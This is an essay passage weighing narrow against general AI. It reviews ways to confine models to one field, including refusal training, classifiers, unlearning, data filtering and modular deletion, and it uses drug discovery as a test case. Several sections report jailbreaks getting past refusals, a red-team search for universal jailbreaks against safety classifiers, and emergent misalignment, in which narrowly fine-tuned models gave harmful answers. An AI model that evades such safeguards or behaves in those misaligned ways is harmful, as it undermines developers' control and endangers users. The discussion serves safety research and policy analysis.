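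Instructions alone were a poor way to restrict a model. A model told to stick to certain classification and writing tasks refused only 42% of unfamiliar off-topic requests, and one told to stick to mathematics and programming refused 28%. Training the model to refuse, typically on about 2,000 permitted requests and as many forbidden ones, worked much better. A technique called circuit breakers, which disrupts the internal activity that a forbidden request would normally produce, raised the two refusal rates to 79% and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the forbidden examples were varied.

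People regularly find wording that gets past a model's refusals. Refusals may still be good enough for a shop, since a customer who gets a free recipe from the model does little harm.

A company could avoid the problem by training a small model only on the permitted subject, but the model might perform much worse. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) compared the two approaches on an artificial task with strings of characters, and the small model was about 30 percentage points less accurate than the general one. This result is weak evidence about medicine or law, though it fits the commercial pattern that Michaud and colleagues described.

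### A general model with biology fenced off

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public could use it as Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies got it as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

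Anthropic's restriction did not reduce the model's own ability in biology. Anthropic added it partly because the model was good at biological tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. One was predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for delivering gene therapies. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models at this by reasoning alone. Chatbots can therefore be good at some biological tasks even if they are very bad at writing out a protein's structure.

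The safeguards did well in early tests, which mostly concerned cybersecurity. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get past the classifiers, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

The biology classifier also caught a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new version in August that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable 5 was not "yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic planned to give approved researchers access through separate programmes.

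The result was almost the opposite of what advocates of narrow AI want. The public got a model that could help with nearly anything except the advanced biology that might lead to cures. Even in advanced biology, the restriction lowered the quality of the answers more than it narrowed the product, because the weaker model is also general. Anthropic also changed the restriction within two months by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and did not have to change the main model. It had good reasons, but a company with worse reasons could do the same.

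Governments can use access limits too. Willison (2026) records that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after their release, to comply with US export controls, and restored them on 1 July. A company can suspend a model this way only while it keeps the weights on computers it controls.

### Fine-tuning for one field

Fine-tuning a general model on medical cases changes its weights but seldom removes much of its general ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" to a model's existing abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, so anyone who can remove the adapter can recover the general model. *Policy-Masked Private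 Experts* (2026) points out that an adapter does not by itself make the underlying model less capable.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Similar training did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code.

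Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effects of the same phenomenon as broad but uneven, with much worse behaviour on some questions than on others. They tried different training schedules to see whether they could teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example of a schedule that did. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training questions overlapped considerably with the changes on the questions used to test general behaviour, so the models had apparently not stored the narrow lesson separately.

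A developer who fine-tunes on sound medical advice probably faces little risk from this. But a large medical data set may contain bad advice that nobody noticed, and a developer who tests the finished model only on medicine could miss the damage.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a trained model lose a chosen skill or body of knowledge. Some methods train the model to do worse on text about the subject, and others push its internal response to such text towards random noise. Barez, Fu and colleagues reviewed these methods in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) and concluded that they typically mask abilities and leave most of the underlying mechanisms in place.

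Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capability. A developer may be able to identify the documents that contain a particular fact, but a capability can draw on facts and skills throughout the model. If specific ways to attack software are removed, the model might still derive them from ordinary programming knowledge, and removing that knowledge too would ruin the model's ability to program. Unlearning can also make a model less safe, because a model that can no longer identify security flaws may fail to catch them in its own code. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the aim is to remove specific records about a person.

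Further training usually restores abilities that unlearning has suppressed, often almost completely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which leading methods lost most of their effect, and notes that even harmless training on another subject can accidentally undo them. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a recovery test in which a standard method soon lost nearly all its effect on biology questions. The paper's own method lost less of its effect, but the model still ended only a few points below its original score.

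Whether a restricted model stays restricted matters a great deal for a policy that would let companies release a general model after deleting the dangerous parts. It may not matter to a hospital that wants an assistant to stop discussing tax.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A model cannot recover information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to learn as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% or 9% of the documents. A gentler version used a second program, late in training, to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

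The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the missing subject, and no better than chance on one form of the test. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject, and the models were still weak at it. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as safeguards added to a finished model. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

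Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A model without medical training could likewise use a medical textbook, at least for simple questions, if its developer connected it to a search tool. The models in the experiment were also fairly weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one got about half the questions right on a multiple-choice test, where always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%.

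It is also hard to find all the training text that teaches a subject. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training material instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of biology.

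The largest models tested had 1.8 billion weights. When trained on token-filtered data, they predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents weakened them less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering was more effective on larger models.

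This is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate two related fields, though answering exam questions is much easier than doing research. A scientist looking for a drug uses biology and medicine together, so a model with only one of them might be of little use.

### Putting a subject where it can be deleted

Filtering requires a new training run for each combination of subjects a developer wants to leave out. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed training on all the data while controlling where the network stores what it learns. Normally, each example can adjust weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that examples about a chosen subject mainly change one region. The developer can delete that region after training.

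The method can work even when the developer has labelled only some of the relevant text. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one position in a network's internal signal, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too. Once a region of the network specialises in a subject, similar material seems to become concentrated there.

In a larger test, they routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting that region damaged the whole model, including its performance on ordinary text, so they repaired it with a little more training. Even after they briefly tried to teach it the subject again, the remaining increase in prediction error was almost six times as large on text about biological threats as on ordinary text (0.182 against 0.032).

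Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to a small part of each layer. After they deleted those parts, restoring that knowledge took seven times as much training as it did after a leading unlearning method. It took as much training as teaching biology to a model that had never seen Wikipedia's articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5%.

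Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with a large core for general knowledge and a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run can provide every combination of the four. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train separate models on filtered data. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and it worked better when half the training text had no labels.

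In one of the researchers' simpler tests, on children's stories, the model with the relevant module off predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A filtered model, never trained on such stories, reached 65%. General knowledge of language and stories had given both models the equivalent of more than half the ordinary training. The gap widened in the tests with larger models, but someone who removes a subject still has to ask how much of it the model can do anyway.

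These methods are designed mainly to stop outsiders from misusing a model, and they do less to restrain its developer. Shilov and colleagues present it as an advantage that a company can keep both the complete model and the reduced one, and Roland and colleagues can restore a subject by switching its module back on. A company that filters its training data can also train another model on the discarded documents if it still has them. Technical limits can therefore help a developer keep a promise to keep its models narrow, but they cannot force it to honor that promise.

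### Keeping one field and removing the rest

Nearly all this research removes one subject from a model and keeps everything else. A chatbot with biology removed can still write, program and do mathematics, so it remains general by any definition in use. Making a narrow medical model would require removing nearly everything except medicine.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a general model to forget everything outside a chosen field, and the model can still respond to a wide range of instructions within that field. But later fine-tuning reverses the forgetting, which suggests that the method suppresses other abilities without erasing them. The experiment also had to start from a general model. A network that started with random weights and trained only on the material for the chosen field could not produce basic language and scored almost zero. That material was meant for adapting an existing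 model, so the failure doesn't rule out training a specialist from scratch on far more text.

| Study | What it removed | What it kept | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | Everything else | The model stayed weak at the subject |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Everything else, including biology | Ten times more resistant than unlearning |
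| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | The rest of Wikipedia | As resistant as strict filtering |
| Roland and colleagues | Any of four specialist subjects | A general core | About as resistant as filtering |
| *Exclusive Unlearning* | Everything outside one field | One field | The forgetting did not last |

The modular models show why the last row is so much harder. Their core stays on for every request because it holds the language and general knowledge that all the modules need. A developer can remove the virology module and keep the core, but can't expect the virology module to work without the core. Roland and colleagues also tried an older design with separate modules and no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each module had to learn basic language from its own text alone. A medical specialist that can talk to doctors will need some of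 that core, and nobody has measured how little would be enough.

Checking that a model has lost every skill except medicine would also be harder than checking that it has lost a single subject such as virology, which the developer can test directly. The developer would have to test the model on law, programming, persuasion and anything else people might want from it, including skills that no one has thought to test.

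*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a compromise borrowed from computer security, where each user gets only the access that a task requires. The system would decide how much of the model's internal computation each request could use. This might make a general model behave more narrowly, but the control is reversible by design, so the full model would still exist.

No one appears to have published an experiment that removed most of a large general model's abilities, preserved its skill in one demanding field, and showed that the removed abilities did not return after further training. The closest large-scale successes are systems like AlphaFold, which never had those other abilities.

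## Medical research as the test case

Both sides of the argument over narrow AI appeal to medicine. Advocates of narrow systems point to AlphaFold, while companies building general ones promise to cure cancer. But inventing a drug involves many different kinds of work, and a tool that transforms one of them may not help with the others.

### How a drug reaches patients

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures cited by Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* The work usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to contribute to a disease and that a drug might block. Narrow systems can rank possible targets by how strongly the data link them to the disease. Insilico Medicine used AI this way to pick a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.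 A general model can read the literature and suggest why a target might matter. With either kind of system, someone still has to test in living tissue whether blocking the protein helps.

Some diseases are much harder than others at this stage. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* contrasts cystic fibrosis, which has a single molecular cause, with cancer, which is a name for over 200 diseases. Before a breast tumour spreads, for example, it sends signals that prepare other organs for its arrival, and a perfect protein predictor would not explain why.

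Next, chemists need a molecule that acts on the target. Insilico's software generated molecules that would form hydrogen bonds with one part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket in the protein, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes. The company went from target to a candidate ready for formal safety testing in roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of the field, puts the usual time at three to five years.

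Narrow models are at their best in medical research, though some famous results were less impressive than they sounded. An early AI system designed molecules against a protein called DDR1, and some worked in cells. But critics pointed out that the system relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the target, and that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* presents halicin, an antibiotic candidate, as a clearer example. A network trained to predict which molecules kill bacteria found it in a large collection of existing compounds.

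The candidate then goes through tests in cells and animals. Narrow models can predict whether a compound will be toxic, because researchers have large libraries of compounds with known effects on people. General models can plan experiments and write the software that analyses them. But cells still take days or weeks to grow, and animal studies can take months. Robots can run some simple tests, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that they still struggle with most biology research, which requires constant small decisions and great dexterity.

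Human trials come last and eliminate most candidates. The table gives US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
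| Phase 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will get through all three phases. If AI made molecules so safe that 90% passed phase 1, the overall chance would rise to only 7% to 9%. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would raise the overall chance to between 12% and 14%. In phase 2, drugs that do exactly what their designers intended often turn out not to help patients, usually because the target was wrong. So AI would probably help most by choosing better targets, which is also the task for which narrow models have the least suitable data.

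In a clinical trial, a narrow model might choose the dose, and a general one might draft the protocol or check patients' records for eligibility. But a trial that measures whether patients are still free of cancer after five years will take at least five years. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo, cited in Transformer, argues that making a drug more likely to work doesn't by itself make it faster to prove that it works.

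### What simulation might replace

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei estimated that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments. His examples of what predictions could replace include toxicity tests in several animal species, trials of many doses, and some of the patients in control groups.

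Nearly everything on that list is a prediction task with a measurable answer, so narrow models could do much of it. Amodei's proposals for faster approval would therefore be useful even without AGI, though they also need good safeguards. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends testing such models against what happens to real patients, not only against other models, and monitoring drugs after approval.

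The most valuable item is probably a better surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood marker that reliably predicts how patients will fare years later. A trial could then finish when the marker changes instead of waiting for patients to relapse or die. But validating the marker requires data from trials that did wait, which are as slow as before. Teslo's preferred reform is to make early human trials easier to start, so that researchers have more human data.

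### Amodei's virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He described this AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including inventing new methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants, and explicitly distinguished it from a better tool for analysing data.

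He begins by claiming that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talent would produce many more of them, for three reasons. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Third, successful projects often had little money, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than resources. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, but doubts it could reach a hundred times, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

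This is a reasonable argument, but each piece of evidence has another explanation. Scientists who make one big discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight, because bacteria have many strange mechanisms and someone in 1990 would have had trouble telling which one would change medicine. Cheap projects that succeeded are also easier to remember than those that failed. Still, an AI system that had read everything and could follow up thousands of neglected leads would very plausibly shorten some of those delays.

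Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. His argument is a good one for infections, where a strong effect can show up within weeks, but it is weaker for drugs against ageing or treatments to prevent dementia, as he partly concedes.

### Javorsky's bottlenecks

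Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute who thinks cancer research can do without AGI, answered him in March 2026. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, she proposed asking whether a lack of intelligence is what limits progress on any given medical problem. She thinks the main obstacles for cancer are poor data, the complexity of the disease, and badly designed research incentives.

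She argues that AI does best where it has complete rules, a clear definition of winning and instant feedback, as in chess, and that medicine has none of these. In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she told the Center for Humane Technology that AI's current medical successes come from scientists who build "bespoke models" on carefully prepared data to solve one problem, and that companies then cite those successes as evidence for superintelligence.

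She also observes that medical knowledge, by some estimates, was doubling every 73 days by 2020, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. This is weak evidence against Amodei, because doubling the number of papers does not double understanding, and he could reply that people need an AI system to make sense of them.

Her stronger point is that there are already more scientists than there are laboratory benches and budgets to support them. If a laboratory can't afford the experiments its staff have already thought of, a million virtual colleagues will mostly add to the list of experiments waiting to be run. Amodei would reply that better scientists choose better experiments from that list and invent cheaper ones. Much of the disagreement is about how far thinking can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured well. Oettl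 (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that software is unusual because nearly every stage is digital, whereas drug discovery includes physical steps that AI cannot repeat digitally. Rapid progress in programming is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance medicine.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that early trials teach researchers about the disease as well as testing their guesses, so skipping them would remove some of the data needed to make better guesses. One reader of Asimov Press replied that an AGI could build faster ways of learning, such as lab-grown organs or accurate simulations, that give answers a hundred times sooner than a trial. This may happen eventually, but regulators would need evidence that the substitute predicts what happens in people, and at first they could get it only by waiting for results in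 people.

Javorsky also objects to the cost of the race to superintelligence. She expects private markets to spend $540 billion on it in 2026, which she compares with the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. The comparison is a fair comment on priorities, but investors who expect to profit from data centres would not necessarily have paid for cancer research.

Javorsky's argument gives only limited support to narrow AI. If the obstacle is missing data, it limits narrow models at least as much as general ones. AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, but Transformer notes that cancer has no equivalent. When data are scarce, a general model can draw on knowledge from other fields, as a human scientist does. Javorsky gives good reasons to doubt that AGI would cure cancer quickly but fewer to think that narrow tools would do it instead, and her own plan relies heavily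 on collecting better data and reforming the research system.

### Barnett's argument about the wider economy

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, thinks AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general digital workers will. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in every hospital, because the scanners needed other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium, that medical research alone would not have built. By the same reasoning, better medical AI would not be enough to cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, because someone also has to develop, manufacture and deliver each treatment.

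He concludes that general agents would speed up progress so much because they can do so many kinds of work, which is also why they worry people. If he is right, nobody can remove the danger without also removing much of the benefit, which is a problem for advocates of narrow AI.

The historical point seems correct, and it exposes a gap in arguments that treat a cure as the product of a laboratory alone. But comparing one protein predictor with an entire digital workforce isn't quite fair, because advocates of narrow AI would allow specialised tools in every industry, including those that make helium and scanners. The example also weakens the case for rapid progress from AGI, since digital workers could design a helium plant quickly but somebody would still have to build it. Human workers built all the industries behind the MRI scanner, so an economy without AGI could presumably support more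 inventions of that kind, though they would come later.

Barnett's claim that usefulness and danger are inseparable holds best for agents that can replace workers across many jobs, which are close to the combination Aguirre wants to forbid. It doesn't hold for a toxicity predictor. So the disagreement is over how much of medicine's future depends on each kind of system, and how long people should be willing to wait. The computer scientist Emma Pierson has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if that meant approaching powerful AI more carefully, though other patients could reasonably choose differently.

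### What biological models have delivered

In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for essentially every human protein. A structural biologist quoted by Transformer looked at the database and felt that everything he had been working on was "just … done". Determining the structures of even a few proteins by experiment could take up most of a doctorate.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, which is closer to what drug designers need. Other models work on genomes. DeepMind's AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of nearby genes. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned from the DNA of a wide range of species, much as a language model learns from text. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, and it can write new DNA. In 2025 researchers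 used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

These genomic models combine broad training with specialization, which people tend to treat as separate. Their developers trained them on enormous collections of sequences, and they can do many jobs within biology but none outside it. This is roughly the kind of specialist that Ngo's view predicts. They are still far from framing their own scientific questions, and a person or a general model has to decide which mutation to look at.

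### How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The table shows three that had reached late trials or review and one that failed early.

| Drug and condition | What AI did | Results so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | Clear or almost clear skin in 69% to 71% of patients, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
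| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Improved lung capacity in a small phase 2 trial | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | In two phase 3 trials of 786 people each | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635, ALS (motor neurone disease) | Identified the candidate | Did not get past an early trial | None |

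Zasocitinib is the furthest along. It completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the rival pill Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). AJMC (2026) reported that only injected drugs had previously achieved clearance on this scale. But the drug is a poor test of AI, because its target was already well known and much of the work was conventional computational chemistry. The head of research at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, says he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

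Rentosertib is a much better test, since AI contributed both the target and the molecule. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, split among three doses and a placebo. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 on placebo. The *TechBio* review puts the smallest improvement that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and lung capacity varies a good deal from one measurement to the next. The phase 3 trial, which began dosing in September 2026, will follow about 320 patients for a year.

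Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 trials, but that the advantage might not hold up in later ones. That would make sense if AI has mostly improved the molecules and not the choice of targets. In that case, by the earlier calculation, the number of drugs that reach patients would rise by a fairly small amount.

Chatbots contributed little to any of these drugs. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and rentosertib was in human trials before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their progress is evidence that narrow systems can take a drug far through development. It is almost no guide to whether general models would do better, because a drug that one of today's general models helped to invent would probably not finish phase 3 until the 2030s.

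### Research assistants that use narrow tools

Some systems pair a general model with specialised tools. At Stanford, Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues built the Virtual Lab, in which copies of a general language model play a lead scientist, an immunologist, a computational biologist and other roles. A human researcher set the goal of finding nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents held meetings, chose to modify four existing nanobodies, and wrote a procedure that combined three specialised tools: the protein language model ESM, a version of AlphaFold, and the molecular modelling program Rosetta.

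The procedure generated 92 nanobody designs, which people then tried to make and test. Most could be made, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus. These tests measured binding, so they don't show that either nanobody would protect anyone from infection.

The general model designed the procedure. The three narrow tools then carried it out in a fixed order, and a person could have run them without a chatbot. An experienced computational biologist could probably have designed the procedure too, though more slowly. Under a narrow-only policy, a laboratory with such an expert would therefore have lost some time, while one without might not have attempted the project.

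Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, deals with an earlier stage. Agents based on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament. They can search the literature and use specialised models such as AlphaFold. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests. At Stanford, Gary Peltz tested its suggestions for liver fibrosis on lab-grown human tissue. Drugs aimed at two of its three proposed targets reduced scarring, while those aimed at two targets he had picked himself did not.

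The co-scientist also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it. The result is less remarkable than it first seemed, because the system had access to an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. But connecting scattered findings is much of what Amodei hopes a virtual biologist will do.

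These tests covered only a handful of targets each, and the people who ran them chose which suggestions to pursue. They are still the best direct evidence that general models can help choose what to study, which is the part of the work where better decisions would make the most difference. No narrow system does this job, because it requires moving between genetics, chemistry, clinical reports and computer code.

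### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to compare because the correct answer is usually known eventually. Narrow systems do very well with images. Breast cancer screening suits them because, as Javorsky says, hospitals have many good mammograms that radiologists have already labelled. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with an AI mammogram reader found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

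General models do better at tasks that require reasoning from a patient's history. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4 scored about 90% on questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, with carefully designed prompts but no medical fine-tuning. Med-PaLM 2, which Google built by fine-tuning a general model for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

In 2025, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It started each case with a short description of the patient, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. One language model simulated a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who kept costs down. With OpenAI's general model o3, the system reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

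The doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, and the cases were rare puzzles, so the gap in an ordinary clinic would be much smaller. More important for narrow AI, o3 alone got about 79% right. Adding the panel of roles raised accuracy by a few points or, in a cheaper setting, kept it the same while cutting spending on tests by about 70%. Most of the system's diagnostic ability therefore came from a general model, although Suleyman cited it as progress towards a superintelligence confined to medicine.

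### What a narrow-only policy would keep and give up

A strict policy like Yampolskiy's would allow the tools that predict structures, design molecules, screen for toxicity and read scans. It could also allow most of the simulations that Amodei wants regulators to accept. It would rule out the research assistants, the diagnostic systems that reason from a patient's history, and much of the help with paperwork. Aguirre's policy would allow nearly all of these, as long as people directed them, and would forbid only something like Amodei's virtual biologist working on its own.

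Using narrow AI instead of AGI may delay any one drug only modestly. Suppose that finding a candidate for a known target normally takes four years, and that trials and approval take seven and a half. Narrow tools that cut the search to 18 months would reduce the total from eleven and a half years to nine. An AGI that found a candidate instantly would save only another 18 months, unless it also shortened the trials.

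The loss in effective drugs could be far larger. Most candidates fail in people, often because researchers misunderstood the disease, and narrow models have not yet done much to reduce this problem. If general systems turned out to be good at choosing targets, doing without them would leave some treatments undiscovered or delay their discovery by decades. The most informative evidence would be Phase 2 results for drugs whose targets a general model chose, but there are too few so far to judge.

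## Whether competition would undo the separation

Narrow tools could do much of what medical researchers need, but a company that sells only narrow tools may lose customers to one that sells more general AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that this kind of competition has already determined the outcome. It says companies will build AI that replaces workers entirely, because it will be far more useful than AI that only helps them. On this view, people can choose only whether to hasten that future or wait for someone else to build it.

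All three are founders of Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. Mechanize sells leading AI laboratories simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks such as fixing software, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Someone uneasy about automating other people's work will find such a job easier to accept if they believe the automation would happen anyway, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

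### The case that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues start from the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Societies with no contact also arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers.

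Barnett and colleagues then argue that bans hold only where people have a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They conclude that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but cannot prevent it.

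The last step in the argument is that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them. For example, a cleaner who earns $150 a day and cleans ten rooms costs $15 a room. A better vacuum that lets the cleaner do 15 rooms cuts this to $10, but every room still needs a cleaner. A robot that cleans ten rooms a day on its own for $50 cuts the cost to $5 a room, and its owner can buy a thousand more without hiring anyone. At $200 a day, the robot would cost $20 a room, more than the cleaner with the better vacuum. The argument therefore concerns the long run, when Barnett and colleagues expect such machines to be cheap and reliable.

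However, a cleaning robot can replace a cleaner without knowing any law or chemistry. The example shows why employers might want autonomous AI, as Gwern also predicts, but not why they would want general AI. Mechanize could be right about jobs even if every machine that replaced a worker were narrow. The argument extends to general AI only if one system that can do many jobs is cheaper or better than a separate system for each.

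### Drago's reply

Luke Drago also has a commercial interest, but on the opposite side. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. In *Technocalvinism*, he compares Mechanize's position to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

Drago's main counterexample to the first premise is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago answers that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. So a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries, which refutes the strong claim that everyone develops roughly the same technologies in the same order. The example is less helpful to advocates of narrow AI, because no rival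 nearby had carts either, so nobody lost a war or a market for lack of them. AI companies, by contrast, watch each other's products closely and copy what sells.

Drago also objects that Mechanize's theory is impossible to disprove, because its founders can say that any technology people gave up was never decisive. This is a fair warning about how to use history, but the theory becomes testable if someone names the decisive technologies in advance, and Barnett and colleagues have named one.

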